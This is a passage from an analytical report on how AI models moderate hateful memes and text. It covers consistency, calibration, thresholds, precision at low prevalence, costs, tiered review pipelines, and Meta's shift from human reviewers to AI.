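Some small changes to content should alter the verdict, such as those that produce the benign confounders in the Hateful Memes dataset, but others should not. Wang and Song tested the second kind with sentences that differ only in the group they name. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) did so by adding explicit or implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and having four language models classify them. Some verdicts flipped, at rates that depended on the type of sign, the ethnicity and the size of the model. A flip can be correct, since the meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on the speaker, but it is harder to justify when the text is abusive whoever wrote it.

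The best evidence for pictures comes from Kelly and colleagues' near-copies. In one group of four near-copies about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The models gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three versions combined. Models from different companies can therefore share a weakness that does not show up on a very similar picture. There appear to be no comparable figures for hateful memes that have been cropped, darkened or saved at lower quality, although users make these changes all the time.

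### Asking another model

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran a very large comparison of systems on identical text. They built 958,500 hateful sentences from a template that combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and usually a call to act against the group. Seven systems scored the sentences from 0 to 1. The prompts for the general models gave no definition of hate, because the researchers wanted to see each model's own. The table shows the average scores of six systems for two of the groups:

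| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Google's Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

The systems differed in more than strictness, since their order changed from group to group. OpenAI's service, for example, gave the lowest score for "woke people" and the second highest for Christians. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2.

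These gaps don't necessarily mean conflicting verdicts, because the systems use their scales differently. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the data that OpenAI's service flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629, so if both score a sentence 0.5, only OpenAI's flags it. They report mainly average scores, so the share of sentences with opposite verdicts is unclear. Part of the disagreement is also about definitions. "Woke people" are not a protected group under most policies, and scores varied less for groups defined by sexual orientation or race than for those defined by education or interests.

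Some differences are too large for either explanation to account for. For sentences that praised Black people but used slurs for them, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's service from 0.018 to 0.142, so the two would give opposite verdicts at almost any threshold.

Those systems date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models with a written policy agree better. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 Bluesky's full policy and 1,000 posts that the network had already moderated. The two models' agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does but is less sensitive to rare labels. Many disagreements were between similar labels, such as "sexual" and "porn", but others affected whether a post could stay up. Gemma 4 classified a post in favour of punching Nazis as a threat, while Qwen3.5 allowed it as a political opinion, and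 each cited a different part of the policy. On the random posts, GPT-5.6 flagged about 50% more than Gemini 3.5 Flash, judging by their published precision and recall.

Two of the researchers then reviewed the conflicts between Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 and chose the better decision in each case. Cohen's kappa for their agreement was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 when annotators labelled the whole collection. The models thus tended to disagree where people also disagreed, so clarifying the policy might resolve more of these conflicts than switching to a better model.

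Moderators can agree and still be wrong. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three language-model moderators agreed unanimously in 143 cases and were wrong in 31 of them (22%).

### Confidence and calibration

A platform could tolerate some inconsistency if the model's confidence showed which verdicts were unreliable. This requires *calibration*, which means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

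The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model judges 100 memes. It has an average confidence of 95% on 60 of them and gets 48 right (80%). On the other 40 its average confidence is 65%, and it gets 22 right (55%). Then:

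ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.65| = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0, but its confidence may not help find its errors. For example, a model that gives every meme a confidence of 70% and is right 70% of the time scores 0, though its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. A second measure, the AUROC for detecting errors, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

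*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) shows how far the two measures can diverge. On clear pictures, a small Qwen2-VL model was 99% accurate, and ECE was low for both its stated confidence and the confidence derived from its token probabilities. Yet stated confidence was no better than chance at detecting errors (49%), while token probabilities detected them well (92%). Calibration was much worse on the darkest pictures, where ECE rose to 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.61 for token probabilities. An ECE of 0.65 from overconfidence means accuracy had fallen to 35% or less. The test did not involve hateful content, so it shows only that token probabilities can carry information that stated confidence lacks.

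On hateful memes, the evidence for token probabilities is worse. Mei and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.525 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B without training on the task. A model that guessed at random with complete certainty on a balanced test would score 0.50. This is one small model, and larger ones may do better. The evidence for stated scores is also poor. In Van and Wu's test, GPT-4o's stated probabilities ranked memes no better than its yes-or-no labels. The wording of a prompt can make stated scores worse. For example, Selvanayagam and Kurti told GPT-4o mini to state its confidence in its final classification before it wrote that classification.

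A third option is to ask several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. *Knowing When to Escalate* compares this method with others, using ten answers per post. It can reveal intermittent errors like model B's, but not consistent ones like model A's. When one of Kelly and colleagues' models got a question wrong six times out of six, repeating the question did not reveal the error.

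### Thresholds

Poor calibration makes the choice of threshold risky. In Sun and colleagues' video system, a small change in the threshold lowered accuracy by 20 points. The effect of a change depends on where the scores lie. Half of the scores that Mistral's service gave to Fasching and Lelkes' hateful sentences fell within a band only 0.014 wide near the top of the scale, so most verdicts would stay the same even if the threshold changed a lot. The middle half of the scores from OpenAI's service spanned 0.747, so even a modest change could reverse many verdicts.

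Fasching and Lelkes asked the general models for both a score and a yes-or-no verdict. Mistral Large switched from "no" to "yes" at a score of about 0.4 for sentences about Christians, about 0.5 for Asian people and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Claude switched at a score close to zero for some slurs. A platform that applied one threshold to these scores would therefore sometimes contradict the model's own verdicts, and more often for some groups than for others.

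### When the model behind the name changes

A provider can replace a model while the platform's prompt and threshold stay the same, and this can change what the platform removes. Suppose a platform removes memes that score above 0.8, because people confirmed that 95% of those memes were hateful. A new version of the model ranks memes in the same order but scores each one 0.1 higher. The platform now also removes memes that used to score between 0.7 and 0.8. A benchmark that reports only AUROC would not show this change, because AUROC depends only on the ranking.

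The changes measured over time range from slight to large. Waibl and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation service with a run from about six months earlier and found that its detection rate had risen by 0.1 points in one comparison and fallen by 1.0 in another. Becker and colleagues sent HateBench's 1,836 requests to the original models again, and the number that GPT-3.5 declined to answer rose from 355 to 1,043. Differences in labelling can explain part of such a shift, since the count for OPT, an open model whose files had not changed, fell from 703 to 24. But GPT-3.5's count moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that OpenAI was serving a different version under that name. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether Google had updated Perspective between the two studies.

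Some providers let customers request a dated version, but they also retire old ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score on random posts in Majumdar and colleagues' study of September 2026. By the time Kelly and colleagues ran their final tests, published in November, Google had withdrawn that model and was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A platform that had tuned a threshold on the older model would have had to recheck the threshold within months.

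The check needs a set of labelled posts and a record of the old verdicts. Comparing overall accuracy is not enough, because GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini were about equally accurate on Hateful Memes but made very different errors.

### How consistent people are

Supporters of automated moderation can reply that human reviewers are inconsistent too, and the figures partly support them. Four people answered the same 136 questions, one from each of Kelly and colleagues' groups. Individually they were right 90.8% of the time, but all four were right on only 86 questions (63%). The five best models averaged 95.5% on a comparable measure, which required four right answers to the same question.

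The selection of questions affected both scores in this comparison. The researchers dropped questions that fewer than three of the four people solved, which raised the human score, and picked questions that some model failed, which lowered the models' scores. On the larger pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on visual questions, where the models were weakest.

In moderation, two reviewers sometimes give the same post different verdicts, as the kappas for the Bluesky posts and for Hateful Memes show. But none of these studies gave one reviewer the same post twice, so they don't show whether people are more consistent than models on the first of the four tests. To find out, a platform could hide repeated posts in its reviewers' queues and send the same posts to the model at the same intervals.

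Human and machine errors also have different consequences. A reviewer's mistake affects the posts in that reviewer's queue, and a second reviewer may well correct it on appeal. A model that reliably misreads a meme will misjudge every copy on the platform, and an appeal to the same model will fail for the same reason. Once somebody notices the error, though, a single correction can fix the judgement for every copy.

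## Error counts and costs at the scale of a platform

In most of the test sets described so far, about a third or more of the items are hateful. On a platform, almost everything people post is harmless, so a detector has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch hate. Its precision can therefore be high on a benchmark but very low on a platform, even if its error rates on hateful and harmless items stay the same.

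### Precision when hate is rare

Precision depends on recall (r), the false positive rate (f) and *prevalence* (p), the share of all items that are hateful. Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory, gives the chance that a flagged item is hateful:

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all items that are hateful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all items that are harmless and flagged.

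Take a detector with a recall of 46% and a false positive rate of 6.6%, roughly the rates estimated earlier for GPT-4V on Hateful Memes. If half of the items are hateful, its precision is:

(0.46 × 0.5) / (0.46 × 0.5 + 0.066 × 0.5) = 0.230 / 0.263 = 87%

If only 1% are hateful, it is:

(0.46 × 0.01) / (0.46 × 0.01 + 0.066 × 0.99) = 0.0046 / 0.0699 = 6.6%

Among a million posts, the detector would flag 4,600 of the 10,000 hateful ones and about 65,300 of the 990,000 harmless ones. A platform that removed everything the detector flagged would take down about 14 harmless posts for each hateful one and leave up 5,400 hateful posts.

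A stronger model helps less than one might expect. On MemeMind, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 57.4% and a false positive rate of about 6.5%. At a prevalence of 1%, that gives:

(0.574 × 0.01) / (0.574 × 0.01 + 0.065 × 0.99) = 0.0057 / 0.0701 = 8.2%

Even with perfect recall, GPT-5.5's precision would be only 13%, because false alarms would still outnumber hateful posts by more than six to one. To reach 90% precision with its actual recall, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.064%, a hundredth of its current rate.

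The usual benchmarks are too small to measure a false positive rate as low as 0.064%. A detector with that rate would usually flag none of the 510 harmless memes in the Hateful Memes test set. A detector with twice that rate would also flag none about half the time, even though it would remove twice as many harmless posts on a platform.

These calculations assume that the detector's error rates are the same on the platform as on the benchmark, which is probably untrue. Many harmless memes in the benchmark are near-copies of hateful ones, while most harmless posts on a platform are more like holiday photographs, which no decent detector would flag. The real false positive rate should therefore be lower than 6.5%, but measuring how much lower would require a test on randomly chosen posts.

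### A representative day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, ran such a test on text. From the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, they drew a random sample of 20,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets, which are rude but don't attack anyone for belonging to a group, were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

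Even 0.7% may be too high an estimate for some platforms, because Tonneau and colleagues count attacks on political groups as hate. Such attacks made up 66% of the hateful tweets in German. Under a policy that doesn't protect political opinions, the prevalence in the German sample would fall from 1.0% to about 0.3%.

The researchers scored detectors by *average precision*, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall across all thresholds. A detector that ranks posts at random scores about the same as the prevalence. Across all the detectors and samples, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and only 9.4% on the random tweets. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, used without examples, and for Google's Perspective:

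| Language and detector | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5% | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| English, Perspective | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9% | 33.5% | 7.3% |
| French, Perspective | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Arabic, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.4% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Arabic, Perspective | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |

Part of the drop occurs because hate is rarer in the random tweets. As Bayes' rule predicts, this lowers average precision even if a detector separates hateful from harmless posts just as well. The figures therefore show the performance a platform could expect, but not how much harder the random tweets are to judge.

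Tonneau and colleagues also found problems that prevalence alone doesn't explain. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that each sample's best detector rated most hateful were offensive but not hateful. Other false alarms quoted hate speech or were replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation. The hateful tweets that detectors missed disproportionately attacked political groups, which academic datasets rarely cover. Detectors did better in samples where the targets of hate resembled those in the academic datasets, but the amount of labelled data made no significant difference.

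The best detector did not get both precision and recall above 50% in any of the samples. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that removing posts automatically with publicly available detectors is too error-prone, and their results support this for the detectors they tested. But their two zero-shot models were small models from 2024 and usually did worse than trained detectors. Larger models may well do better. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) cites several studies in which proprietary language models detected harmful content more accurately than the best commercial tools.

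There is still little evidence on how well large multimodal models do on random posts. The Bluesky test described in the previous section used models from 2026, but only 27 of its 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so each one missed lowers recall by almost four percentage points. Some of HateDay's samples also contain few hateful tweets, with only 31 from Kenya.

Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how much work people would have if they checked the tweets that a detector ranked as most likely to be hateful. To catch more than 80% of the hate, they would have to check at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English. At 30 seconds each, that is 42,500 hours of work, or about 5,300 eight-hour shifts, every day. Checking 1% of tweets would catch only 20–40% of the hate in most samples.

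### What models and reviewers cost

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost and accuracy of multimodal models with those of professional reviewers. The researchers work for Zefr, a *brand safety* company, which keeps advertisements away from content that advertisers want to avoid. They used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content.

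The models received each video's title, description, thumbnail and transcript, and either up to a minute of the video or still frames from it. Levi and colleagues divided the policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video features alcohol, and a program combined the answers by fixed rules. A "yes" to any question about drugs, alcohol or tobacco put the video in the single category covering all three.

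When a "yes" to any one question puts a video in a category, the verdict is easy to trace to the question that caused it, but each added question is another chance of a false alarm. If three questions each wrongly get a "yes" for 5% of harmless videos, and the mistakes are independent, about 14% of harmless videos will end up in the category.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost | Cost per video |
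|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 | 1.8 cents |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 | 1.7 cents |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents |
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents |

GPT-4o cost 15 times as much as Flash-Lite and had a lower F1. Images accounted for $381 of its $419 cost, but its F1 was 0.87 with or without them. Flash-Lite's F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.91 when it received the videos. Single words caused some of the models' mistakes. For example, all of them classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction under drugs, and the Gemini models classified adult content about "sex toys" as children's content.

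Flash-Lite's F1 score is almost as high as the human reviewers' at 3% of the cost, but 55% of the test videos belonged to the category in question. The published precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 17% for Flash-Lite and 2% for the reviewers. If only 1% of videos belonged to the category, precision would be about 5% for Flash-Lite and 33% for the reviewers. In a million videos, Flash-Lite would raise about 170,000 false alarms and the reviewers about 20,000.

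However, the reviewers' score is probably too high, because a senior colleague calculated it by checking a sample of their reviews. Someone who sees an existing verdict is more likely to accept it in a borderline case than someone who judges the video afresh. The labels used to score the models also came from these reviewers, so a model lost points whenever it disagreed with Zefr's usual interpretation of a rule. A fairer comparison would score both the models and the reviewers against labels from a separate team.

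None of the three categories was hate, and recognizing hate usually depends more on understanding allusion and intent than recognizing a cigarette does. Zefr also has a commercial interest in how well such systems appear to work. The study is therefore better evidence of how much costs differ than of how accurately these models would detect hate.

These costs are from 2025, but a more recent comparison also found large differences. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, tested a classifier that Airbnb uses to find violations of its rules on pricing and payment. Fine-tuning a small open model on hundreds of thousands of examples raised its F1 from 0.563 to 0.902, about the same as the best proprietary models. The tuned model typically answered in 35 milliseconds, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 900. At thousands of posts a minute, those two models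 cost around a hundred times as much.

Large models can be cheaper for a small forum, since a rented graphics processor costs the same whether or not it is busy. Gibson and Elmalaha found that the two large models were cheaper below about 15 to 30 requests a minute. Thirty requests a minute is about 43,000 posts a day. A forum of that size could use a large model with a written policy and avoid collecting hundreds of thousands of labels.

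### Dividing the work between models and people

A large platform can run a cheap classifier on every post, send the suspicious ones to a large model, and have people judge those that remain doubtful. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, use a similar division to screen requests to chatbots. They observe that a small model can reliably handle many requests and only a small fraction need a larger one. *Not everything needs an LLM* (Yoon, 2026) describes a system that removes personal details from text summaries. A cheap model makes two narrow checks on each summary, and 98.7% of the summaries never reach the large model.

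Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which 10,000 are hateful. It sets the classifier's threshold low, so that the classifier passes on 90% of hateful posts and 10% of harmless ones. The large model then removes the clear violations, clears the posts it considers harmless and sends the rest to people. The rates in this example are invented:

| Step | Hateful posts | Harmless posts |
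|---|---|---|
| Classifier clears | 1,000 | 891,000 |
| Classifier passes on to the large model | 9,000 | 99,000 |
| Large model removes | 5,400 | 495 |
| Large model clears | 900 | 89,100 |
| Large model sends to people | 2,700 | 9,405 |
| People remove | 2,430 | 188 |
| People leave up | 270 | 9,217 |

The platform removes 7,830 hateful posts and 683 harmless ones, a precision of 92%. It misses 2,170 hateful posts, nearly half of them at the first step. People review 12,105 posts. At 30 seconds each, this takes about 100 hours, or 13 eight-hour shifts. Without the large model, they would have to review all 108,000 posts that the classifier sent on, which would take 900 hours.

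At Zefr's costs per video, the large model would cost about $2,000 a day and the reviewers about $7,900, compared with $650,000 for having people review everything. Most posts are quicker to judge than a video, so the real costs would probably be lower. The reviewers would still account for most of the cost, although they would see only 1.2% of the posts.

In this example, the large model's error rates apply only to posts that the classifier sends to it. A platform can't take these rates from a benchmark, because the harmless posts that reach the large model are the ones the classifier flagged as possibly hateful. If the large model removed 5% of those harmless posts instead of 0.5%, it would take down 4,950 of them, and the precision of the whole system would drop from 92% to about 60%.

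Posts that the classifier clears are also hard to check. In the example, 892,000 cleared posts contain 1,000 hateful ones, or about one in 900. To find 100 of them, enough for a rough estimate of what the classifier misses, a reviewer would have to read around 89,000 randomly chosen cleared posts. Users can report some missed posts sooner, but they are unlikely to report hate that circulates only among people who approve of it.

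Setting thresholds also requires labelled posts. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta choose a threshold that meets a target for precision or recall on a labelled set. They report that trained experts produce only a few hundred labels a week. At a prevalence of 1%, 300 random posts contain about three hateful ones, far too few to measure recall. A platform therefore has to search for hateful posts to label, then correct for the sample no longer being random.

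### Small models that apply a written policy

In 2026, several companies released small models that read the policy with each post, as large models do but fine-tuned classifiers don't. They are quick because they return only a score or a choice from a fixed list, instead of writing an answer word by word. Their makers call them *decision models* or *System One models*. The second name comes from the psychological term for fast, unreflective judgement.

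PolicyLM-1.7B, a model from the company Musubi, scores a message on several policy categories at once. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) describe it as fast enough for live chat, whereas models that write out their answers can take seconds per check. Their announcement doesn't include accuracy figures. They advise platforms to compare models on accuracy under their own policy, cost, speed, and how easily a model adapts when the policy changes.

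In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) measured the accuracy of two such models, TypeSafe's Jev and the open-source Laya. One test used HateModerate, a set of sentences labelled according to 41 rules in Facebook's hate speech policy. The models had to pick the rule that a sentence broke, or answer that it broke none.

Given the written rules, Laya flagged practically every sentence. Its accuracy at telling violations from permitted sentences was 59.3%, so about 59% of the sentences must be violations. This makes it possible to estimate how many permitted sentences Jev flagged:

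| What Jev received | Violations flagged | Permitted sentences flagged (estimated) | Exact answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written rules | 98.2% | 68% | 29.4% |
| The rules and five similar labelled sentences | 96.5% | 52% | 51.6% |
| Only the five labelled sentences, with code names for the rules | 92.6% | 30% | 52.5% |

Given only the written rules, Jev flagged two-thirds of the sentences that the policy allows. Labelled examples greatly reduced these false alarms, and Jev raised the fewest when it was given no rules, though in that test it could choose only between "no violation" and the rules broken in the examples. This is a poor result for a model whose main attraction is that it can follow a written policy. Ordinary posts would probably cause fewer false alarms than these sentences, but a platform would need to confirm that on its own posts before letting Jev remove anything.

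Larger models may not be much better at this kind of task. Mazzoni and Failla also used PluRule, a collection of Reddit comments, half of which break a rule of their community, so answering "no rules broken" every time would score 50%. Jev scored 48.4% with the written rules, and 53.6% when it also saw similar labelled comments. In the results published with PluRule, GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% from the comment alone and 57.7% with the best choice of added context. Jev without examples was about seven points less accurate than GPT-5.2 with the comment alone, but neither model is accurate enough to enforce the rules unaided.

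Jev did better on 3,689 Bluesky posts labelled safe or unsafe, where it received written descriptions of any pictures. Its accuracy was 84.4% without examples and 87.4% with five similar labelled posts. The examples raised its estimated recall from 66% to 82%, but also raised its false positive rate from about 8% to 10%. If 1% of posts were unsafe, only 7–8% of the posts it flagged would be unsafe, with or without examples, so Jev could be used as a first filter but not to remove posts by itself.

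A filter's confidence also has to indicate which of its verdicts are doubtful. When Jev classified posts as "safe" or "unsafe" with the help of examples, its confidence was at least 80% for 71.9% of the posts, and 94.3% of those verdicts were correct. The published figures imply that only about 67% of its other verdicts were correct. Sending those other posts to human reviewers would have given them 28% of the posts and about 70% of Jev's mistakes. Laya's confidence was no use for this, since its confident verdicts were correct 63.4% of the time, compared with 66.0% for all its verdicts.

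Vendors report smaller losses. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) scores models on how closely they follow the criteria they are given. Zentropi's small model, CoPE-B-S1, scores 0.766, compared with 0.777 for GPT-5.4 and 0.622 for Jev, and costs $0.01 per million tokens, compared with $2.50 for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scores only 0.516, although it beat GPT-5.4 on every task in the RuleSafe-VL test described earlier. The two tests measure different things, so both rankings can be right, but a platform can't assume that either applies to its own policy.

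Memes are also hard for small models that read only text. PolicyLM-1B judges text, according to Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, and a written description of a picture can leave out the detail that makes a meme hateful. A text-only filter at the first step would clear the skunk meme based on its caption, and the large model behind it would never receive the picture. Some small models do accept images, such as the 3-billion-parameter model in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*.

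## Social media companies' use of AI in place of human reviewers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented example of a social media company using large language models to do its human reviewers' work. But it publishes too little for outsiders to tell how well the models perform, and much of the evidence comes from company statements and anonymous employees.

### Meta's move away from human review

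Facebook's classifiers have long removed some posts automatically and sent others to human reviewers. By May 2025, language models were doing some of the reviewers' work. Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) quotes Meta's quarterly integrity report, in which Meta described the models as "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". Meta was also using them to take posts out of the review queue when it was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rules, so that reviewers could focus on likelier violations. Mistakes at that step are hard to notice, because no reviewer sees the post and its author has no reason to complain.

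Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models and that Accenture is one of the companies that have supplied moderators. According to Meta, AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still make the riskiest decisions, including those about appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

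None of the early results in the announcement concerns hate speech. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. A third identified a fake shop from its real logo, very low prices and odd web address. Scams often have concrete signs like these, but a hateful meme may combine a picture and a caption that are each harmless alone, so these results provide little evidence of how well the systems detect hate speech.

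By June, AI models were handling half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. Meta wanted them to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarizes the same report but dates this change to 2025. If that is right, much of the shift came before the March announcement.

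These percentages are easy to misread. The 90% in the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, is a share of tasks, not of staff. The tasks left to people are probably the slow ones, and if the remaining 10% took three times as long as the average task, people would still be doing 30% of the original work. Similarly, half of the requests that used to go to reviewers is much less than half of all moderation decisions, because most decisions never went to reviewers.

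Contractors are losing work first, heise online reports, because Meta is not renewing contracts with some of the companies that employ them. The 8,000 jobs Meta cut in May 2026 also included some in its own integrity teams, which work against hate speech, incitement and coordinated disinformation, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* by the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups.

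A Reuters investigation from August 2026 describes the wider plan behind the cuts. According to Politis' summary of it, *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta's leaders considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60%, then dropped a second wave of layoffs after employees protested and AI produced disappointing results. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, telling staff in July that AI agents had not progressed as fast as the company expected. The investigation covers Meta's workforce in general, so it is not evidence that AI moderates badly, but it does show that Meta has planned cuts around abilities it expected AI to have before AI had them.

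### What employees say

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who called the shift to AI moderation a "mess", summarized in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Some of the remaining teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee repeatedly tried to reach teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it is now much harder to get a complicated case reviewed, even for people who know someone at Meta.

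An insider had already told the Financial Times much the same in June. According to The Decoder, this person said that the models remove harmless posts or make them nearly invisible, and that such a fast rollout needed more oversight. heise online also reports a complaint that Meta lacks adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects this complaint.

Employees are likely to know if a team has disbanded or a complaint went unanswered, but they are less able to judge whether wrongful removals have become more common, because they see only the cases somebody complained about. Those who fear for their jobs may also judge the AI systems replacing them harshly. Their remark about languages is more credible because published tests of other models found similar results.

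Harrison Dupré quotes Meta as replying that in its latest tests the new systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. Both sides could be right, because an average can improve while results in Amharic or Bengali get worse. The figures also don't cover how long an appeal takes or who answers it.

### What the 13% and 10% could mean

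The reply does not define a mistake, and the definition decides whether users lose more harmless posts or fewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test contains 1,200 posts that break the rules. Human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them rightly and 100 wrongly, and miss 300 violations. An AI system that finds 10% more violations removes 990 of them and misses 210. The number of harmless posts it removes then depends on what "13% fewer mistakes" counts:

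| What counts as a mistake | Reviewers | AI | Harmless posts the AI removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless post removed | 100 | 87 | 87 |
| The share of removals that are wrong | 10% | 8.7% | about 94 |
| A harmless post removed or a violation missed | 400 | 348 | 138 |

Under the first two readings of Meta's wording, the AI removes slightly fewer harmless posts than people do. Under the third, it removes 38% more harmless posts than people do, and the improvement comes entirely from catching more violations. The wording fits the first two readings better but does not rule out the third.

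AI can make more errors in total than human reviewers even if its error rate is lower. If it reviews twice as many posts as people did and wrongly removes a 13% smaller share of them, it wrongly removes 74% more posts.

The average could also hide a poor result on hate speech. If 80% of the reviewers' mistakes concerned scams and 20% concerned hate speech, the AI could make 30% fewer mistakes on scams and 55% more on hate speech, and the total would still fall by 13%. In March, Meta reported over 60% fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation, so if that result is part of the average, other areas must have improved much less or got worse. The average could also hide poor results in some languages. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but it gives no accuracy figures for any of them.

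In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta says that it compares the systems' decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". "Fewer mistakes than humans" may therefore mean that the AI agrees with senior reviewers more often than ordinary reviewers do. This is a reasonable test of whether the AI follows Meta's rules, but it is less useful for posts on which senior reviewers would disagree with each other. It also matters whether the senior reviewers judged each post before seeing the AI's verdict. The comparison also depends on the ordinary reviewers' working conditions, since a reviewer who has 20 seconds per post and doesn't know the local dialect is easier to outperform than a native speaker who has two minutes.

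The choice of posts would also affect the figures. A sample from the review queue would contain a higher share of hateful posts than a random sample, and would leave out any that the first filter wrongly cleared. To check Meta's claim, an outsider would need to know how many posts the system correctly removed, wrongly removed and missed for each policy and language, how Meta drew the sample, and who labelled it. Meta promises to keep sharing "both successes and challenges", but its account of the tests gives no sample size or results for hate speech.

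Meta presented the 13% and 10% averages in November as its latest results, but heise online and The Decoder give the same figures in their summaries of the June report. Either both averages stayed the same, to the nearest percentage point, after five more months of work, or Meta repeated an old result.

### Which models do the work

According to both summaries of the Financial Times report, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but recently told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It is unclear which version of Gemini Meta used, how far the switch has gone, and which model produced the 13% and 10% figures. If the figures come from Gemini, they may not apply to Muse Spark.

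Meta's systems are probably not zero-shot. The Decoder reports that Meta trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers, and heise online adds that some of these decisions came from appeals. Such training should help, as it did on the Hateful Memes dataset, so Meta's systems may well detect hate better than Gemini or GPT-5 with a plain prompt. The low recall of zero-shot models on memes is a reason to ask Meta for its own systems' recall on memes, but it is not an estimate of that recall.

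Appeals are especially useful training data because they contain the cases where the first decision was most open to doubt. But if AI takes over more of the reviewing, people will make fewer new decisions for models to learn from. Models trained on old decisions would apply past standards unless Meta keeps paying people to judge new slang and jokes.

Smaller companies generally don't have their own models. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties organization, states in *Algorithmic gatekeepers* that most platforms use ready-made language models. Users of those platforms usually can't find out which model assessed their post, what policy it was given or what confidence threshold it had to meet.

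### The case for automation

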